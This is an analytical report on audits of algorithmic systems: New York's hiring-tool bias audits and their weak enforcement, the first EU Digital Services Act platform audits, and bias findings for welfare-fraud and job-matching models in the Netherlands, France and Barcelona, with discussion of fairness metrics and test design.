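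DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination ..." and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that DCWP rarely asked it to.

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for detecting violations without complaints, or to commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

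The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has more money, more staff and a Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). The agency divides its attention among hiring tools, personalized pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

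New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to handle complaints. Neither measure changes what the yearly audit must calculate.

### The first audits of large platforms

The DSA audits are much broader, with topics ranging from content moderation to advertising. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three, and KPMG audited TikTok.

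The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than financial accounts. Under it, they can gather evidence in five ways: inspecting documents, code or settings; watching a procedure; questioning staff; getting confirmation from outsiders; or repeating a procedure themselves. These methods suit an accounting control, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today. But a recommender system continually learns from new data, so its behavior may change without anyone deciding to change it.

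Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors had checked three duties that apply equally to all four platforms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
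| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported checking that the system sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Accepted the age that users state; the platforms show no ads to users identified as minors | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, and gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers are contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

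For the first duty, EY checked whether YouTube's options affected its recommendations and whether Facebook's users could find the options there. A platform could pass the second check with a prominent option that did nothing. EY did not report how large the effect was on YouTube. KPMG tried to establish whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the period, but wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

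TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG audited TikTok but none of the other three platforms, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from KPMG's stricter approach and how much from TikTok's compliance. An auditor who wants to keep a client may still notice that admitting uncertainty led to a worse result than claiming "reasonable accuracy" without giving an error rate.

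The advertising checks mostly covered explicit categories. An advertiser that cannot select "diabetes" may still reach many people with diabetes by combining permitted interests that act as proxies. To detect this, an auditor would have to look at who receives the ads.

Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests. This was also the auditors' first round, and the researchers expect methods to develop in later rounds.

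### The test the auditors could have run

None of these checks followed simulated users over time, as researchers and journalists already do. Solarova and colleagues suggest testing compliance with the ban on profiling minors by using two sets of automated accounts, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Both sets have the same mix of interests, such as gaming or fitness, and watch videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor then counts the ads that match each account's interests.

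This test would provide evidence of what the platform does, but the proposed criterion needs changing. The researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the younger accounts do not get significantly fewer matching ads than the older ones. With too few accounts, they would nearly always reach that conclusion, because the test could not detect a real difference. A platform that profiled minors half as much as adults could also pass, even though the law doesn't permit that.

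A better test would compare the younger accounts with each other. The auditor could assign the interests at random, build up the viewing histories, and then have all the accounts watch the same videos, since a platform may also match ads to the video on screen, which does not require profiling. If the gaming accounts still got more gaming ads than the fitness accounts, the platform must have used their histories.

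Such accounts would be registered with the age they are meant to represent, so they could not show what happens to a 15-year-old who claims to be 20. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers have had trouble reproducing the results of such audits. Auditors can't use simulations to check a platform's security procedures or staffing, so simulations would supplement the accounting firms' work rather than replace it.

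Auditors cannot simply rely on a platform's own explanations. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

### Audit-washing

Critics use the term audit-washing for presenting a weak audit as proof that a system is safe or fair. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A report based entirely on test data marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

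The usual reply is that even weak mandatory audits are useful because they create paid work for auditors, who can then improve their methods, and a public record that others can examine. Some evidence supports this. By late 2024, at least 11 organizations had produced audits under Local Law 144, and some auditors have criticized the law from experience. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits at the firm Eticas.ai. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), reports problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it covers.

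Publishing the audits has been more useful than the audits themselves, because outsiders could not have criticized them otherwise. DCWP found companies to review because researchers had collected their reports, and the Comptroller could then show how much the agency had missed. In Europe, anyone can see from EY's published audit that it gave no error rate for YouTube's age checks.

The record of New York's audits exists mainly because volunteers and researchers preserved it. The city has no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023, only 13 of which had a successor for 2024. Three firms produced more than half of the reports, and audits have increased in number but not yet improved in quality. An auditor that demands complete data may lose business to one that accepts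 random scores, as long as the regulator accepts both.

It is also unclear how much reassurance the weak audits provided. Trained students struggled to find them, so few job seekers can have been misled. Employers choosing a product are more likely to read them, but nobody has measured how the audits affect their decisions. We also don't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures from before it took effect and no complete list of tools in use since.

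### What an audit law has to settle

The DSA avoids the problem of missing audits because its audit requirement applies to platforms above a set number of users, and the European Commission names those platforms, so everybody knows whose reports to expect. A hiring law could come closer to this by covering all software that scores or filters applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results. That would also cover some unimportant tools, so lawmakers might exempt small employers.

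Better data would have prevented many of the faults in the New York audits. The city could require auditors to run any invented applicants through the real tool, report each employer's figures separately from the pooled ones, and calculate selection rates at the cutoff the employer actually uses. Missing information on race and sex is harder to fix because applicants can decline to give it, but auditors could publish the range of possible ratios.

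Setting a pass standard is the most difficult problem. Without a standard, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. If the city made 0.8 the minimum for every group, more than half of the published audits would fail, some because of chance in small groups. Employers would also have more reason to choose a flattering period or data set. The standard would therefore have to allow for sample size, and the regulator would need to check the underlying records.

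Other states have relied on liability instead of mandatory audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits, though courts may consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues. The law therefore gives employers a reason to test but doesn't require them to disclose the results.

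Publication works best if the employer files the audit with the regulator, which keeps every version in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, along with a standard format and a version number for each tool. Filing would not remove employers' fear of lawsuits. Lawmakers could offer some legal protection to employers that publish a bad result and promptly fix the tool, but applicants the tool had already rejected might lose their chance of compensation.

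The regulator also has to find the employers that file nothing. It could require every large employer to submit either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. A false statement would itself be a breach, and the regulator could check a random sample. Vendors' customer lists could also help identify these employers, since one vendor may supply hundreds of them. The Comptroller's staff looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints. The city has the same difficulty with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

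## What audits of public agencies' systems have found

Most audits of public agencies' systems began because outsiders asked for evidence, not because a law required regular testing. What auditors could find depended largely on the data the agency gave them, which ranged from totals for groups of parents to five years of case records.

### Dutch childcare benefit: totals for groups

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when it checked their claims for childcare benefit. In 2013 it developed a risk classification model to select new applications and changes to existing ones for staff to examine by hand. The agency's own review, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, has a separate part on the model's use of nationality.

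Dozens of parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) that the Dutch benefits authority had discriminated against them because of their foreign origin. No parent could show this from their own file, so the Institute compared groups of parents from 2014 to 2018. It published the results in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely as others to be suspected of fraud.

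That figure describes the authority's whole approach to fraud, and the model was only one part of it. If the model had selected parents of foreign origin twice as often as other parents, and staff had then treated the selected ones as suspects four times as often, the figure would also be eight. Totals don't show how much each step contributed, or how many parents in each group had made mistakes in their claims.

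The totals were still strong enough to change the parents' legal position. Nextens reports that the authority must now prove, for each complaint, that it did not discriminate, a requirement the government had wanted to avoid. In November 2022 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament that the cabinet had read the findings with great attention.

### French family benefits: a formula without the people

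France's national family benefits fund, CNAF, has used a risk model since 2010, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). Every month the model gives each recipient of family or housing benefits a score from 0 to 1, and a high score can lead to an inspection. More than 32 million people live in these households.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked CNAF for the source code. CNAF objected that fraudsters could use it to create convincing false files, but released older versions after the French commission on access to administrative documents issued an opinion on the request. The group published these versions in November 2023. Its *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* covers the versions used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2018, with six variables still hidden in the first and three in the second.

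The model adds up about 40 weighted inputs. The coefficients range from −0.81 to +0.89, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A standard formula turns the sum, z, into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A coefficient of c multiplies the odds of an overpayment by e^c, called the odds ratio. The largest coefficient, 0.89, multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

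La Quadrature du Net had the formula but no real files, so it invented five two-child households and calculated their scores, varying only the inputs for work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. A well-off family scored far lower than a family on minimum income benefit (RSA) or one with a disabled parent who worked. Single parents also scored high, although the group found no variable for single mothers. One input is the total number of months the adults in the household worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent.

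The group had to make many assumptions to fill in about 30 variables for each household, and it presents the scores only as an indication. Five invented households also can't show how many real people score high. The group expected CNAF to reply that it now had a fairer model, and argued that no version could avoid targeting poor people. The model looks for overpayments, most of which come from honest mistakes, and people make the most mistakes with benefits that depend on complicated rules about income and family.

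CNAF could use the same argument to defend itself, since it implies that the high scores are often accurate. But accuracy may not be a sufficient defense in France, where anti-discrimination law also protects people who are vulnerable because of their economic situation.

### The French case goes to court

In October 2024, 15 organizations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon the model. They still didn't have the current code. A year later they obtained better evidence, an internal CNAF study of the people with the highest scores. CNAF had given it to its ethics committee, on which some of the claimants sit. One claimant, the social workers' association ANAS, published a December 2025 court filing that gives these figures for the model then in use.

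| Benefit received | Share of all recipients | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum income (RSA) | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| In-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) | 33% | 56% | 56% |

RSA recipients were about seven times as likely as everyone else to face a score-based check: (51/13) / (49/87) ≈ 7. People on the in-work benefit were about 2.6 times as likely.

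The claimants' next filing, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), reports that CNAF disputed that its own study was reliable or significant. CNAF said the model concerns low-income households more by design, and that random checks would put more pressure on other groups. It also argued that it needs the criteria anyway to calculate benefits. The claimants replied that the study covered all recipients in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the result, and that using a criterion to calculate a benefit is different from using it to decide whom to inspect.

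The claimants are right about the sampling error, but the figures they cite don't show how often checks on each group found an overpayment. Without those rates, nobody can compare the precision of the flags between groups or tell how many people in each group faced needless inspections.

CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its code on 15 January. The claimants say that five days later it was still arguing in court to keep its current code secret. In the new model, receiving more than €250 a month of the in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.6 or 2.7, depending on which of two formulas applies. Earning twice the minimum wage multiplies them by 0.4 or 0.5. CNAF had also tested this version in its study and found that single parents, benefit recipients and households with a non-EU national were still over-represented among the top scores.

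CNAF also argues that the score is not a decision about anyone, because staff decide whether to open a check and don't see the scores. However, staff work from lists sorted by score, and according to minutes of a CNAF ethics meeting quoted in the filing, they check almost every file in the top 1 percent. The claimants therefore argue that the score itself is the automated decision, as the EU's Court of Justice found for credit scores.

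The same working group had warned that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). In January 2026, La Quadrature du Net announced that ten more organizations had joined the case (*CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). No ruling has been reported since.

### Rotterdam: the model and its training data

The city of Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for possible fraud and investigated those with the highest scores. According to *Rotterdam risk score*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the trained model.

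An auditor who has the trained model and real records can score real people instead of guessing what a typical household looks like. She can then change one characteristic at a time and count how many people move into the group that the city investigates. The journalists found that the scores appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam told the journalists it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF also confirmed to them that it had never audited its model for bias. Both agencies had the data for such a test years before any outsider did.

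Rotterdam's model disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have foreseen this from the categories the model used and the history of the Dutch welfare system. If so, the city might not have needed the test to identify the problem. A reviewer with only a list of the inputs can object before launch, but can't measure how large the effect will be.

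### Amsterdam: a fairness correction that failed in live use

Amsterdam tested its model, Smart Check, which predicted which welfare applications deserved further investigation. Caseworkers had previously made that choice. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 inputs, none of them gender, nationality or ethnicity, and flagged any application with a score above 0.56. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, an employee then reviewed each flagged application.

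Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents and code in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned counts of correct and incorrect flags. The counts covered eight characteristics, three datasets, and the model before and after a correction for bias.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
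|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not be flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a disadvantage for foreigners, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

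This choice has a drawback. The second and third rows imply that about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch ones should not have been flagged. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7 percent, equal to the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged 34 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who should not have been flagged (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones.

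The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had also been biased, but they had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

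To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the trial data. But the gap between these two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

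When base rates differ between groups, no model can equalize every fairness measure, but a badly made model can still be improved on several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the point when it calls this sort of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time, by the city's measure, the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreigners. The city also investigated more people than before, but its investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the project in late November 2023.

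The threshold was probably too low for real applicants, which could explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The model had replaced the caseworkers entirely, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare with the model's. If it had left a random tenth of the applications to caseworkers, it could have seen whether they too had begun to flag different people.

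Lighthouse Reports had to trust the city's counts. It saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. An auditor who relies on an operator to run tests can ask it to save the exact data and code for every published figure.

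### Barcelona: seven stages of a hiring process

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

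The audit covered the whole process, and found important information missing at every stage.

| Stage | Who decides | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A vacancy arrives | The employer | A procedure for questioning unnecessary requirements |
| 2. An analyst takes it on | The agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst picks search terms | The analyst | A record of the terms |
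| 4. The analyst searches the platform | The analyst and TalentClue | A record of the filters, and access to the matching logic |
| 5. The platform returns profiles | TalentClue | A record of whom the search left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | The analyst | Reasons for including or rejecting people |
| 7. The employer chooses | The employer | Systematic data on the outcome |

Women made up 51.5 percent of the registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those figures give an impact ratio of about 0.93. However, women were at a disadvantage in shortlisting for the better jobs.

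| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

The agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and it was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27 percent of the matched candidates but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. Among people aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3 percent of the men and 10.4 percent of the women.

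Galdón-Clavell concludes that a conventional audit of overall outcomes, such as New York's, would have passed the system. That conclusion depends on what the auditor counts as selection. An auditor who compared women's and men's overall shortlisting rates for 2017 would have found a gap of about 6.5 percentage points. The reassuring figure for hires is also less reliable than it looks, because the agency did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent employers a shortlist.

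### How far the Barcelona figures can be trusted

The records don't include candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so the audit can't show whether equally qualified women and men had the same chance, or whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. TalentClue withheld its matching logic and any fairness tests it had run from the agency and the auditors. People over 55 make up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force but are missing from the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may have removed them from the file.

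Some of the evidence concerns very few cases. Only 285 records belong to non-binary candidates. Analysts shortlisted 10 of these (3.5 percent), whereas the men's rate of 11.9 percent would have produced about 34. The gap is unlikely to be chance if each record belongs to a different person, but a few candidates who each appear dozens of times could distort the result. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is weak evidence of a disparity because it forwarded only about 0.5 percent of Spanish candidates. At that rate, there would be none among 285 records nearly a quarter of the time.

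The results for people born abroad are less usable. The paper reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 percent of the 242 non-EU candidates, but even one person would be 0.41 percent of that group. The figures for missing data are also inconsistent. If 24 percent of the records did not list a gender, about 378,000 would remain, but the paper counts more than 240,000 women and more than 240,000 men.

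Eticas, Galdón-Clavell's audit organization, both devised the method and carried out the audit, using staff time and funding from an EU research project that limited the scope to bias. The operator did not pay for a favorable result. But the paper recommends continuous monitoring with help from outside evaluation providers, a service an audit firm could sell. The paper acknowledges the agency's cooperation but does not report that the agency changed anything.

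### Why a test of the model is not enough

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded when they did so. An auditor who submitted matched profiles to the platform might find that it ranked women and men identically, but this test would not detect an analyst using the filter to exclude all women. The auditor also couldn't identify those women later, because the agency didn't record whom a search left out.

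Small differences at successive stages also multiply. The overall impact ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage:

R = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

If women pass each of three stages at 90 percent of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths benchmark, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which falls below it. A later stage can also offset an earlier disparity in the overall figures, but that does not help the women the search left out.

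The auditor can calculate the product only if someone has recorded how many people from each group entered and left every stage. Barcelona Activa would need to save its search terms, filters and discarded candidates. A welfare office would need to record which flags its staff dismissed, because a caseworker who dismisses flags more readily for some groups changes the outcome without changing the model. In the French case, the order of the list matters as much as the formula. If CNAF shuffled the flagged files before inspectors saw them, the scores would stay the same, but the people with the highest scores would no longer be almost certain to be checked.

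### Results that go out of date

In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell knows of no change to the model. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18 to 9 percent, which by itself shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. The impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so women's position improved, but by less than the fall in percentage points suggests.

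An agency can follow such changes by recalculating the rates regularly. Detecting a gap of 1.3 points at these rates takes about 7,600 records per group, according to the sample size formula given earlier. Barcelona Activa collected some 8,300 records a month, half of them for women, so it could have run this check every two months, or somewhat less often because some candidates appear more than once. Non-binary candidates had about five records a month, which is too few for this check on any schedule, so somebody would have to read the individual files.

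Monthly checks at the 5 percent level would produce about three false alarms in five years, so the agency could decide beforehand to investigate only when two checks in a row show a gap.

The EU's AI Act makes the vendor of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it after sale. But in a case like Barcelona's, the operator holds most of the records needed for monitoring, while the vendor holds the matching logic. Unless their contract requires them to share these, neither can monitor the whole process.

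### The same system at each level of access

Because Amsterdam documented so much, Smart Check shows what each kind of access would have been worth.

| What the auditor holds | What she could have found | What she would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Totals of investigations by nationality | Which group the city investigated more often | Whether the investigations were justified, and whether the model or the staff caused the gap |
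| The formula, without data | Which of the 15 inputs raise the score | The nationality gap, because nationality is not an input |
| The model and its training data | A gap in the original model, and how the correction changed it | The reversed bias in live use |
| Results of the live pilot | The reversed bias and the extra investigations | How caseworkers would have decided the same applications |
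| Records of every stage, with some cases left to caseworkers | How much the model and the staff each contributed | Effects on people who never applied |

More access did not always lead to a more accurate audit. An auditor with only the counts from Amsterdam's live pilot would have known that the correction had not worked, while one with the corrected model and the earlier data, but no live results, would have had good reason to report that it had. Zaccour and colleagues found in their simulations that totals can be very reliable for measuring a gap, and Amsterdam's experience suggests that recent totals can be more useful than detailed records from an earlier period.

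### What made agencies change

The Institute's analysis changed the burden of proof when a parent complains. It came too late to stop the Dutch childcare model, which the tax authority had permanently shut down two years earlier, in July 2020. The scandal had also already brought down the government, in January 2021.

A court did end another Dutch system, SyRI, which was used to identify possible welfare fraud. Galdón-Clavell notes that the District Court of The Hague found SyRI unlawful in 2020 because it violated the right to private life. The claimants therefore did not need to show a measured gap between groups to win.

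Sources disagree about when Rotterdam stopped using its model. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation, but *Rotterdam risk score* gives 2021 as the last year of use. If the earlier date is right, the journalists did not cause the city to stop, though they may have discouraged it from starting again.

In France, a campaign, press coverage, an opinion from the document access commission and a lawsuit all preceded the publication of the current code, so no single one of them can be credited with it. CNAF (2026) presents the new model as part of its policy of reducing overpayments and back payments. Recipients may be affected more by another change it describes, which is that CNAF now fills in their declarations with income data from employers and other bodies. Recipients accept 96 percent of these declarations without corrections.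 If most overpayments come from honest mistakes, this prevents some of them without CNAF having to predict who will make a mistake.

The new model also complicated the lawsuit. The claimants had challenged CNAF's refusal to abandon the version in use in 2024, and in January 2026 they still did not have its code. They therefore asked the judges to end CNAF's permission to use the model from 1 January 2026 if the main claim failed, arguing that the new version is unlawful too.

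Amsterdam is the only one of these cases in which a measured bias clearly contributed to stopping a system, and the city, which ran the system, measured the bias itself. It had written down beforehand what the model was supposed to achieve, tested it on real applications for three months, and made no published commitment to continue. Lighthouse Reports reported on the case in 2025, more than a year after the decision. Caseworkers continued to handle the applications, and when the city last checked, they had wrongly investigated women more often than men.
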